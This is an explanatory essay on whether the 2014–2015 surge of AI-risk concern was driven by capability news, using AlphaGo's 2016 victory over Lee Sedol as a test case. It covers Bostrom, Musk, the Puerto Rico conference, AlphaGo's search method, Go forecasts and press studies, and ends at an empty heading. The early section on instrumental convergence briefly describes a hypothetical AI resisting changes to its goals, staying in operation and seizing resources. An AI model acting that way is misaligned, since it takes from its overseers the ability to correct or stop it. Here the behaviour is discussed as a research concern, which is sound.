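# AlphaGo's 2016 victory as a test of whether the AI-risk concern of 2014–2015 depended on capability news

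## The 2014–2015 wave of AI-risk concern and what AlphaGo can test

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will do serious harm. The debates covered here are mostly about people losing control of systems more capable than they are, and AI safety is the work of preventing that. Before 2014 hardly anyone did this work for a living. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in mid-2014, and by the end of 2015 the subject had famous advocates, a programme of research grants and a great deal of press coverage.

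People who lived through this wave of concern and people who later wrote its history disagree about what started it. Some credit capability news, meaning public reports of AI programs doing things no program had done before. In their view, these reports made an old worry look pressing. Others credit a book, the respected people who endorsed it and the donors who followed, and think particular laboratory results mattered rather little.

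In March 2016, a few months after the wave of AI-risk concern had formed, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, had built the program. The victory was major news about AI capabilities. It came too late to explain the concern of 2014 and 2015, but it reached many of the same newspapers, donors and researchers, so their reactions are some evidence about what had moved them earlier.

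### The field before 2014

The arguments are much older than the wave. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is itself an intellectual task. A machine better than any human at every intellectual task could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one in turn. Good called this an intelligence explosion. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes how Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea into a more formal case for worry in the 2000s.

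Much of the case rests on two claims. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so we shouldn't assume that a more intelligent system will be kinder. The instrumental convergence thesis, which builds on work by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, is that nearly any goal gives a capable agent the same intermediate aims of staying in operation, resisting changes to its goal, and acquiring resources. Bostrom's stock example is a system built to make as many paperclips as possible, which has reason to turn the whole planet into a paperclip factory and to stop anyone who tries to interfere.

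That reasoning does not depend on what AI could do in 2014. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* dates Bostrom's paperclip paper to 2003 and Omohundro's paper to 2008, so the change in 2014 was not mainly in the argument.

The institutions were few and small. Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, in 2000, and Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) followed at Cambridge. The newest was the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and several colleagues launched in May 2014, according to FLI's *Our history*. Farquhar (2017) found in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* that FHI and MIRI together did almost all the AI safety work of 2014. In *An Astounding Year*, a MIRI post of July 2015, its executive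 director, Nate Soares, wrote that fewer than five people were working full-time on alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what its makers want) in the summer of 2014.

### From *Superintelligence* to OpenAI

One prominent warning came out before the book. On 1 May 2014, Tegmark, the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek, and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, an article in The Independent, that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last. The occasion for the article was a film starring Johnny Depp. The article also mentioned recent landmarks in AI, including self-driving cars, a computer's win at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and phone assistants such as Siri, but it did not list deep learning, the technique behind most of the progress that people later remembered.

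Bostrom's book followed in the summer. On 3 August Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes" (Pasick 2014, *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*). The US release was still four weeks away, according to East Idaho News' *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014). That a local news site was already covering a book by an Oxford philosopher suggests how much attention a tweet from Musk could attract.

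Musk warned about AI again at MIT on 24 October, saying that it could be the "biggest existential threat" to mankind. *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014) reported the remark to readers of *Time* and *Fortune*. Late in the year he posted a comment on the website Edge. The comment soon disappeared, but a reader had copied it into a forum post, *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, and the International Business Times' *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* quoted the same words. Musk wrote that the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" was within five years, ten at most, and that people without "direct exposure to groups like Deepmind" had no idea how fast the field was moving. He had such exposure as an early investor in the company.

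Hawking returned to the theme on 2 December, saying in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He was answering a question about an upgrade to the system he used to speak, which contained a simple form of AI, and no new result had prompted the remark.

Several participants treat a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015 as the turning point. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) organised it, with money and help from CSER and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had been funding the field for years. The programme, in FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), ranged from labour markets and liability law to a session titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", at which Bostrom and Musk both spoke. The organisers kept journalists out and asked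 participants not to repeat each other's remarks without permission. All three founders of DeepMind (Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman) sat on the scientific organising committee.

About 80 people came. Conn (2015) wrote in *2015: An Amazing Year in Review* that few AI researchers had been thinking about safety beforehand, and that by the end "essentially everyone" had signed an open letter. Soares remembered arriving ready to argue with sceptics and finding quick agreement instead. Both were insiders with a stake in the story, since Conn was writing FLI's newsletter and Soares was writing just before a MIRI fundraiser. The attendees were also not a representative sample of the field, because the organisers chose them.

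Still, the letter drew prominent signatories. Press coverage on 12 January, such as *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), focused on Hawking and Musk signing alongside scientists from Google, Microsoft and IBM. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three best-known figures in deep learning, also signed, and the list eventually passed 8,000 names. The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), made a mild request for research to ensure that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It does not mention superintelligence or extinction, so signing it is weak evidence that someone feared either.

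On 15 January Musk announced a gift of $10 million to FLI for research grants. CSER (2015) explained at the time that most of the money would go to technical work on AI, and the rest to economics, law, ethics and policy. Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, quoted the stated reason for the gift: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". FLI gave the same account that summer in the press release in Kumar (2015), *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, which said that seeing such wide agreement moved Musk to give. That may well explain the gift, but it cannot explain Musk's concern, which he had been voicing since August.

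Early in 2015 Bill Gates said that he agreed with Musk and did not understand "why some people are not concerned". In March Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak also expressed concern.

On 1 July FLI announced grants totaling about $7 million to 37 teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants. Most of the money came from Musk and the rest from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that later became the field's largest funder and was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Three teams planned to build systems that learn what people want by watching them. A MIRI project concerned keeping a superintelligent system's interests in line with human values. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon wanted AI systems to explain their decisions. Other grants funded work on the economic effects of AI and on human control of weapons. Most projects were due to start by September and run for up to three years, so the grants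 produced little research before 2016.

By December the sums had grown. *The AI Wars* (Conn, 2015), that month's review of the field, lists $15 million for a new Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and $1 billion in commitments to OpenAI, a non-profit research company that Musk, the investor Sam Altman and a group of researchers announced on 11 December. OpenAI's founders expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of the $1 billion in the next few years. They wrote in OpenAI (2015) that it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society and equally hard to imagine the damage it could do "if built or used incorrectly".

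Some researchers still did not share the concern. Conn was writing about a symposium held that month at NIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, where LeCun and Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, both declined to spend time on human-level AI because they thought it was too far off. Ng compared worrying about it to worrying about the difficulties of travel to Alpha Centauri. LeCun, who had signed the open letter eleven months earlier, saw no reason why anyone would build an instinct for self-preservation into a machine.

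### Capability news in the same years

AI was improving fast throughout this period. From 2012, deep learning, which trains large neural networks with many layers on examples, overtook older methods at recognising images and then spread to speech and translation. In December 2013 DeepMind showed that one such program could learn to play several Atari games from the screen's pixels. Google bought the company the next month. A fuller version of the program, which reached human level on many of the games, appeared in *Nature* in February 2015.

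### Two explanations of one wave

The capability explanation is that this progress, and news of it, caused the wave. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the executive director of CSER, who had been at Puerto Rico, gave the clearest statement of it from the time. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he asked "Why now?" about the conference and the letter, and answered that deep learning and related methods had kick-started rapid gains on problems where progress had been very slow. Effects on society that had seemed far away "now suddenly seem pressing", he wrote. The signatories of the open letter also said that progress in AI made the research timely. Wozniak had for years dismissed the idea that machines might overtake people within decades, but recent progress made him start to consider it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Wozniak concerned about AI* (2015). An explainer on the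 Pressenza news site says the subject was suddenly in the headlines because AI had passed many milestones that experts had thought decades away only five years before, but the piece is undated and may have been written after AlphaGo.

Wozniak's statement is the most telling of these, since he described a change of mind and named its cause. Ó hÉigeartaigh's is less direct than it looks, because the effects that had come to seem pressing were lost jobs, accidents with self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. He wrote that most experts thought human-level AI, which was what worried Bostrom's readers, was at least decades away and possibly centuries. Someone could agree with all of this and conclude that deep learning had made AI policy urgent, while remaining about as worried as before about losing control of AI.

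The ideas-and-endorsement explanation is that books, respected endorsers and donors caused the wave, largely independently of particular results in AI. Peter, an investor who blogs about AI and had given money to MIRI, offers the most developed version in *The AI Safety Landscape* (2016). He asked what had changed since mid-2014, when Yudkowsky could still complain that almost nobody outside MIRI worked on the problem, and gave most of the credit to *Superintelligence*, for a reason that had little to do with its contents. The book changed discussions among people already interested in the subject less than he had hoped, but he thought it made others feel able to voice concern in public because it looked academic and neutral enough to cite, unlike the same arguments from Yudkowsky and MIRI. Peter was writing in December 2016, nine months after Lee Sedol's defeat, but his account does not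 mention AlphaGo.

Farquhar also dates the field's growth from the book, but that doesn't show the book caused it, and "since *Superintelligence*" may be little more than a convenient marker. Soares put the turning point at Puerto Rico. In *The AI Wars*, Conn attributed the year's change of mood among researchers to the book's growing readership, the conference, two open letters, the famous names in the papers, and Musk's money, but did not list any technical results.

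Scientific American's *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?*, a 2015 column, makes a stronger claim, that Gates, Hawking and Musk were all responding to an initiative of Tegmark's. This is plausible for Hawking, who wrote an article with Tegmark. It oversimplifies Musk's case, because he was recommending Bostrom five months before Puerto Rico, and The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) aligned him with Bostrom when it revisited the story. Gates fits the endorsement story best. He named Musk as someone he agreed with, and he did not expect machines to be strong enough to worry about until a few decades after they had begun taking over jobs, which suggests that he was not reacting to a recent result.

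Burden and colleagues, writing about the field's history in 2023, say that the attention generated by *Superintelligence* and deep learning together drew in talent and funding. They are more cautious about the book alone, saying that its publicity "may have contributed" to the growth that followed. They don't try to estimate how much each contributed.

The main puzzle is why arguments about AI risk that had been in print for a decade caught on in 2014–2015. Peter's answer is that they lacked a respectable author and format until 2014. The capability explanation is that AI did not visibly work until around then. Both changed at nearly the same time, so we can't tell from the dates which one mattered.

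Musk's case illustrates the difficulty. In public, he gave two reasons for his concern: Bostrom's book, which he had read, in August 2014, and the agreement of researchers in January 2015. He also had a view into DeepMind, which he mentioned in a comment that most people never saw. The record of 2014 doesn't show whether his public reasons were the real ones, or whether what he saw at DeepMind had alarmed him and Bostrom gave him a way to talk about it.

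The FLI grants offer slight evidence that deep learning was not what drew applicants. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) noted that some cutting-edge topics in AI, including deep learning, were somewhat under-represented among the winning projects. If excitement or alarm about deep learning had been filling the applicant pool, one would have expected more of these projects. But it also reported that some strong proposals from leading institutions had dropped out between rounds, perhaps because the grants were small relative to the effort of applying, and that would produce the same gap.

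It's also possible that both explanations are right. Progress in AI may have made people willing to listen, and the book and the conference may have supplied the arguments they heard. In that case, the useful question is how much concern a large advance in AI would have produced without a new book or new endorsers.

### What the match can show

The match between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, held in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016, is about the closest we can get to rerunning 2014 without Bostrom. It brought sudden capability news to a very large audience on known dates, without a new book like *Superintelligence*. If reports of AI progress were what drew newspapers, donors and researchers to AI risk in 2014, the far more dramatic news in 2016 should have drawn in more of them or deepened their concern. If they were mostly responding to arguments from people they respected, the match should have made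 little difference to the existing trend.

The inference depends on a general claim about what these audiences respond to, and it is only as strong as the assumption that they responded to the same kinds of things in 2016 as in 2014. If that assumption holds, the two explanations predict different results for four outcomes after the match. None of the authors above made such forecasts, so the table lists the predictions their explanations seem to imply.

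| After March 2016 | If AI progress and news of it drove the wave | If ideas and endorsements drove it |
|---|---|---|
| Worry in the press | Articles about AI become more fearful, loss of control comes up more often, and the change outlasts the week of the match | Articles about AI multiply, because the match is news, but the share that express fear hardly moves, or moves when someone like Musk or Hawking speaks |
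| Money for AI safety | New donors appear, or existing ones give more than they had already planned, through decisions that date from after the match | Spending grows along lines that donors laid down in 2015, and new money comes from people whom the arguments had already reached |
| New researchers | More people move into safety work in the months after the match, especially from machine learning, where they could best judge the result | People arrive as grants and posts open up, through books, courses and acquaintances, with no bunching after March 2016 |
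| Stated reasons | Funders and researchers name AlphaGo, or faster progress than they had expected, as a reason for acting | They name Bostrom, the arguments, colleagues or the standing of those already concerned |

The best evidence for choosing between the columns is decisions that people made because of the match. A jump in the number of articles about AI would not help, since a world-class player losing to a machine makes news whatever anyone thinks about extinction. Nor would growth in safety spending during 2016, because the FLI grantees were only then starting to spend what Musk had given the year before.

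The test is also asymmetric. A marked response on several rows would count against the ideas-and-endorsement explanation, which gives little reason to expect one. A flat response would count less strongly against the capability explanation, because its defenders have three replies. The first is lag, since foundations and universities move slowly and a decision made in the spring of 2016 might not lead to a grant or a hire until 2017. The second is saturation, the possibility that the people most open to persuasion had already been persuaded. The third is anticipation, the possibility that insiders had reacted to DeepMind's progress before the public heard of it, and so learned nothing new from the match in Seoul.

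These replies are more plausible for some rows than for others. Anticipation is a serious possibility for Musk, who knew DeepMind from the inside, and for anyone who had talked to its founders in Puerto Rico, but it hardly applies to newspaper readers. Saturation is believable for donors, who were few, but much less so for machine learning researchers, since Ng and LeCun were still dismissing the problem three months before the match. Lag matters a great deal for money and almost not at all for the press, which published its stories the same day.

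## The match and how far it ran ahead of expectations

The reaction to AlphaGo is informative only if its win changed what people thought AI could do. Some specialists in computer Go were astonished, a few AI researchers had expected something like it, and DeepMind had known for months. The reasons computers had been bad at Go, and what DeepMind did about them, help explain why expectations differed so much.

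### Why Go was hard for computers

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Both can see the whole board and there is no luck, so a computer with unlimited time could find the best move by following every line of play to the end, but in practice there are far too many lines. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, gives about 35 legal moves per turn and 80 moves per game for chess, and about 250 and 150 for Go. Multiplying out the choices gives roughly 35^80, or 10^124, possible games of chess and 250^150, or 10^360, of Go.

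Chess is also too big to search completely, so chess programs look a limited number of moves ahead and score the resulting positions with a formula that experts wrote by hand. Nobody could write a good formula for Go, where the value of a stone may depend on a fight on the other side of the board fifty moves later. From 2006 the leading Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a position by playing many fast, partly random games from it to the end and counting the wins. This brought them to the level of strong amateurs. In 2013 the program Crazy Stone beat the professional Yoshio Ishida, but only with a head start of four stones.

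### How AlphaGo chose a move

DeepMind kept the tree search and added neural networks to do two jobs, suggesting moves and judging positions.

The team first trained a policy network to predict the moves of strong players, using 30 million positions from games on an online Go server. The network takes a board position and gives a probability for every legal move. It predicted the human's move correctly 57% of the time, against 44% for the best earlier system. The team also trained a much cruder predictor, which was right only 24% of the time but took two millionths of a second per move instead of three thousandths. This made it fast enough for AlphaGo to play out whole games with it.

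A copy of the policy network then played against earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made the moves that had led to a win more likely and those that had led to a loss less likely. The retrained network beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without looking ahead, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program. The best previous network, which had learned only from human games, had won 11% against Pachi.

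DeepMind trained the value network last, to estimate from a position who will win. When trained on every position in a collection of human games, each labelled with the game's result, the network memorised games because neighbouring positions differ by one stone and share a label. DeepMind therefore had the self-trained policy network play itself and took 30 million positions, each from a different game, as training data.

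During a match, AlphaGo combines these parts in a search. It runs thousands of simulations from the current position, and at each step of a simulation it follows the move with the highest score:

score = Q + bonus, where the bonus is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of earlier simulations that included the move, P is the probability the policy network gives it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The search may therefore choose a move because it has done well so far, or because it has a high P and has rarely been tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of one fast game played from there to the end. It then uses that average to update Q for every move that led to the position.

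In a small example with made-up numbers, AlphaGo has three plausible moves, and the policy network gives them probabilities of 0.6 (A), 0.3 (B) and 0.1 (C). A certain win counts as +1 and a certain loss as −1, and the bonus is exactly P / (1 + N).

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move tried | Value network | Fast game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A | +0.2 | −1 | −0.40 |
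| 2 | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | B | +0.4 | +1 | +0.70 |
| 3 | −0.10 | 0.85 | 0.10 | B | +0.3 | −1 | −0.35 |
| 4 | −0.10 | 0.28 | 0.10 | B | +0.2 | +1 | +0.60 |

Move A starts out ahead because it is what a strong human would most likely play. The first simulation goes badly, which cuts its score to −0.40 + 0.6/2 = −0.10, and the search turns to B. One bad result in the third simulation isn't enough to put it off B. At the end AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often, so here it would play B, although the policy network had thought A twice as likely. (In the real program the bonus also grows with the total number of simulations, so that C would get its turn eventually.)

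AlphaGo's search uses the policy network trained to imitate human players. The version trained further through self-play is stronger on its own but made the search weaker. Silver and colleagues presumed this was because humans consider a wider range of promising moves.

### From a private win to AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo first beat a professional behind closed doors, winning all five games of a formal match against Fan Hui, the European champion, between 5 and 9 October 2015. Fan Hui won two of five informal games played at a faster pace. DeepMind submitted its paper to *Nature* on 11 November, and the public heard about the result on 27 January 2016, a day before the issue's date.

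For the last weeks of the 2014–2015 wave, a small group knew something important about AI progress that almost nobody else did. Ilya Sutskever of Google, who co-authored the paper, was also a founder of OpenAI, which launched a month after DeepMind submitted it. That doesn't show that AlphaGo had anything to do with the founding of OpenAI, but anticipation of capability news may have played a part in at least one of the events that defenders of either explanation would cite as support.

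In January, the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go* (2016) noted that it was still unclear how the program would do against a top player. Fan Hui held the second-lowest of nine professional ranks, and Lee Sedol held the highest. Google DeepMind (2016) announced the details of the match on 22 February and called Lee the best human player of the last decade. Lee at first expected to win 5–0. *The Human Dethroning Continues* (Conn, 2016) says many outlets reported that he lowered this to 4–1 after learning how the algorithms worked. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis told Northwestern University's Medill news service that the Korean press gave AlphaGo a 5% chance, but that the company's internal tests suggested otherwise.

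AlphaGo won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth. The best-known moment came in the second game, when its 37th move struck commentators as a mistake. Lee spent more than 12 minutes on his reply. DeepMind's engineers looked up the probability of a human playing the move and found it was about 1 in 10,000. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) explains that this figure comes from the network that imitates humans. The search had overruled that network's prediction of what people play, as happens with move B in the example above, but on a much larger scale.

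In May 2017, at Wuzhen in China, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world. In October DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself. That may have been the bigger result for judging the state of AI, since it answered the complaint that AlphaGo had needed millions of human moves to learn from.

March 2016 is therefore an imprecise dividing line. If AlphaGo made someone worried in February 2016, a comparison of the months before and after the match would count that person as unaffected by AlphaGo. A longer comparison would allow for delayed reactions but would also include later events, so a grant made at the end of 2017 could have been influenced by Ke Jie's defeat, by AlphaGo Zero, or by neither.

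### What people had forecast

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) was the book at the centre of the 2014–2015 wave of concern about AI risk. Its table of game-playing programs put the best Go programs of 2012 at the level of a very strong amateur, 6 dan in fast games. They had been improving by about one dan, or rank, a year. If that continued, Bostrom wrote, they might beat the human world champion "in about a decade".

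The rate was reasonable given the evidence at the time. A 2012 message on a futurist mailing list, *Zen19 is now at 5-dan in Go*, lists the ranks of Zen, a leading program: 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012. Zen earned these ranks on the server from which DeepMind later took its training data.

In May 2014 *Wired* ran an article by Alan Levinovitz on Go, the game "computers still can't win". The American Go E-Journal's *Wired Magazine on "The Mystery of Go"* (2014) recommended the article as thorough. Levinovitz asked Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom said, adding that he did not like making predictions. Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of the chess computer Deep Blue, had given much the same answer in 2007. Hsu was nearly right about the date, but he wrongly doubted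 that Monte Carlo techniques would play a significant part.

Others expected superhuman Go sooner. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in program strength and predicted it in four years. Early in 2015 Michael Bowling, whose team had essentially solved a form of two-player poker, said it would take five years at most.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
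| Hsu | 2007 | About ten years | About 2017 |
| Yamashita | 2011 | Superhuman play in four years | 2015 |
| Bostrom | 2014, on data to 2012 | World champion beaten in about a decade, if the trend held | 2022–2024 |
| Coulom | May 2014 | A win without handicap in maybe ten years | About 2024 |
| Bowling | Early 2015 | Superhuman play in at most five years | By 2020 |

Bostrom's estimate was six to eight years too late, if we count the win over Lee as the event he had in mind. Coulom's was off by more, because a program beat a professional without a handicap only 17 months after he made it. Yamashita's was a year too early.

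Most accounts of the match mention only the late forecasts. Silver and colleagues wrote that experts had believed the feat to be at least a decade away, and Conn wrote that most AI experts still thought so at the end of 2015. But nobody had surveyed the experts. To support the claim, Silver and colleagues cite publications from 2000 and 2002, which were already more than ten years old, and the *Wired* article with Coulom's guess. The evidence that experts generally expected to wait another ten years is weaker than the claim's frequent repetition suggests.

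Still, people who built Go programs were surprised. Coulom said that it "happened faster than I thought", in a *Wired* report that Angela Guess excerpted on Dataversity. David Fotland, who had also written a Go program, called the jump "completely unexpected and unprecedented" in Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*. By contrast, Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* describes the last comparable event, Deep Blue's challenge to the world chess champion, as widely expected. IBM's team had spent more than a decade on Deep Blue.

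### Was AlphaGo ahead of the trend?

Miles Brundage, who was studying how to model progress in AI, argued that the win over Fan Hui was impressive but less sudden than it seemed. He wrote before the Seoul match, in an essay that FLI published in March 2016. His main point was that people were comparing AlphaGo with programs that had far fewer resources.

The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, more than any earlier Go program had reported using. Its strength depended heavily on hardware. On the Elo scale, which Go programmers use to measure strength, a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of the time. By Brundage's reading of DeepMind's tests, the same program went from around 2,200 points on the least hardware, an amateur's level, to well over 3,000 on the most, a professional's level.

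Since 230 points is also roughly one amateur rank, the extra hardware was worth three or four ranks, or three or four years of progress at Bostrom's rate of one rank a year. That is about half the gap between his forecast and the match. The conversion is rough, but it suggests that a good part of the surprise came from Google's willingness to pay for computers.

Brundage also noted that DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook's rival program had one or two. Even so, Facebook's program had gained two or three ranks in a few months by using neural networks, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* dates the interest in deep networks to late 2014 and lists cheap processing power and corporate sponsorship among the causes of later gains. Brundage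 thought AlphaGo might be a few years ahead of the published record. He wasn't sure it was ahead of a trend adjusted for hardware, data and effort, partly because nobody had worked out such a trend.

This is a good argument against treating AlphaGo as a complete surprise, but hardware can't fully explain its strength. On a single machine with 48 ordinary processors and 8 graphics processors, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. It also won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone after giving it a head start of four stones, the same advantage an earlier version of Crazy Stone had when it beat Ishida. Stuart Russell told Conn that he was perhaps most impressed by how well AlphaGo played with its search turned off, when it did not look ahead at all.

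Progress among published programs had also slowed. If Zen had kept gaining a rank a year, it would have been at about 9 dan by the start of 2016, but it had only just reached 7. A forecaster watching those programs would have been pushing back their predicted date until a few months before the announcement.

Over a longer period the progress looks gradual. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* finds that programs took more than 30 years to get from human beginner level to superhuman play. They covered the last stretch, from strong amateur to champion, in about four years. Brundage drew the general lesson that the range of human skill is narrow compared with the difference hardware can make to a program's strength, so a large project might cross it in one go.

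Two assessments of AlphaGo from 2026 differ in emphasis. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, marked the tenth anniversary by repeating that AlphaGo had arrived "a decade before many experts thought possible", and dated the modern era in AI from it. This is the company's own account of its best-known success, and it doesn't mention the forecasters who got the timing about right. Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, describes AlphaGo as fairly standard pieces that DeepMind combined at very large scale with careful engineering. He thinks scale was the only technical problem with Go, a view close to Brundage's in 2016. Hassabis includes AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better algorithms, among the applications of AlphaGo's approach, whereas Dean doubts that it inherited the ideas. Both count AlphaProof, which proves mathematical statements, as a true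 successor.

If Dean is right, AlphaGo was less of a conceptual breakthrough, but it was no less surprising to people in 2016. Someone who learns that a problem needed only money and known methods might reasonably worry more, because other hard problems could be solved the same way as soon as a rich company decides to try.

### How strong a test this makes

The size of the surprise matters most if nobody responded, because the lack of a response counts against the capability explanation much more after a real shock than after a mild surprise. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the capability explanation gives an 80% chance of a visible response to a real shock, and the ideas-and-endorsement explanation gives 20%. No response would then be four times as likely under the second explanation as under the first. If the match was only a mild surprise, the capability explanation might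 give just a 30% chance of a response. No response would then have a probability of 70% under the capability explanation and 80% under the other, so it would hardly favour either.

The match was a big surprise to the general public. Over 200 million people watched it, by Hassabis's count, and most of them had no reason to know about Yamashita's graph or Facebook's program. Machine learning researchers were less surprised in March because they had been able to read the paper since January, but the two announcements together were a big surprise to most of them. The match was hardly news to people close to DeepMind.

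It is harder to say how donors and safety researchers took the result. Those who had read *Superintelligence* had seen a forecast for Go that proved years too late, and progress that much faster than expected ought to have worried them. But two pages before that forecast, Bostrom explains that people once assumed a chess champion would need general intelligence, and that a special-purpose algorithm turned out to be enough. He writes that Deep Blue's successors "can do no other" than play chess. A reader persuaded by this could have seen AlphaGo as progress only in games.

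The AI researcher Francesca Rossi told FLI in January that DeepMind's techniques seemed general enough to be useful outside games, and Bostrom found AlphaGo more interesting than Deep Blue for much the same reason. Brundage was more guarded. He thought AI researchers were getting better at general methods for building narrow systems, and that AlphaGo was more evidence of this than of progress toward general systems. On that view, someone could be very surprised by the result in Seoul and still have little reason to change their mind about losing control of AI.

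## Press coverage and public worry before and after March 2016

The match was bound to put AI in the news, so a study of the press has to measure attention to AI separately from worry about losing control of it. The two can move in opposite directions. For example, a newspaper might run 100 articles about AI in three months, five of which mention loss of control. If it then runs 50 reports on the match and one of them mentions it too, the number of such articles rises from five to six, but their share falls from 5% to 4%. The share is usually the better guide to how fearful the coverage is, but a large number of ordinary match reports can lower it even if no one has become less worried.

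### Thirty years of The New York Times

The longest record of worry about AI in a newspaper comes from Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. They collected everything The New York Times had published since January 1986, more than 3 million articles, and kept the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". That left just over 8,000. Three paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, read each paragraph. They rated how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was about AI's future, and ticked any of eight hopes and seven concerns that they found in it. One of the concerns was that humans lose control of powerful AI systems, as in the *Terminator* films. (A future in which a "singularity" leaves humans dead or replaced was a separate concern, so the loss-of-control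 figures may miss some of the most extreme fears.)

The three workers often disagreed, and Fast and Horvitz decided that one vote out of three was enough to count a paragraph as expressing a concern. They had tested this rule on one concern, military uses of AI, by checking every paragraph that any worker had ticked. About a fifth of those paragraphs did not express the concern. Requiring two votes removed all the mistakes but also 41% of the correct paragraphs. Many of the concerns were rare, so Fast and Horvitz preferred to accept some mistakes.

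The lenient rule makes the figure for any single year less reliable, but it probably didn't create the long-term trend. If mistaken ticks were about as common in 1988 as in 2015, they raised the share by a similar amount in both years, which would make a real rise look smaller.

Attention to AI fell after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and climbed steeply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. But the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control grew, and in the last few years it was more than three times its 1980s level. The number of AI articles had also grown, so a regular reader would have come across the idea far more than three times as often.

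The rise in attention began almost five years before *Superintelligence* and about three years before deep learning's first big successes at recognising images. Fast and Horvitz say the cause is unclear, but note that the rise followed a revival of neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar in California, where computer scientists had discussed the long-term future of AI. Horvitz had co-chaired the panel behind the meeting. A Times article from 2009 described computer scientists as "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI and debating whether to limit research that might lead to loss of human control. That description fits both explanations of the 2014–2015 wave, since progress had alarmed the scientists and their alarm had made the news.

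By 2015 the newspaper was attributing the worry to famous people. One article from that year, quoted by Fast and Horvitz, sets out the two main problems that lead "people like Mr. Musk and Mr. Hawking to worry". "Doomsday" was among the subject keywords most closely associated with AI between 2010 and 2015. "Chess" was one such keyword in the late 1990s, after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, so a game between a champion and a computer had influenced AI coverage once before.

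The study provides very little evidence about whether AlphaGo did the same. Fast and Horvitz say in one place that their data end in May 2016 and in another that they end in June, between eleven and fifteen weeks after the last game in Seoul. They report results by year, so their 2016 figure mixes the ten weeks before the match with the weeks after it. Their workers also found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average. Even if recent years had several times as many, a few more or fewer articles would have changed the figure for early 2016.

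Fast and Horvitz also checked whether the trend extended beyond one newspaper. They trained a program on the workers' labels to recognise worry about loss of control and ran it on every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. The share of worried posts followed much the same course as in the Times. Worry was therefore growing among ordinary internet users as well as journalists before AlphaGo's 2016 victory.

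### News studies that run past the match

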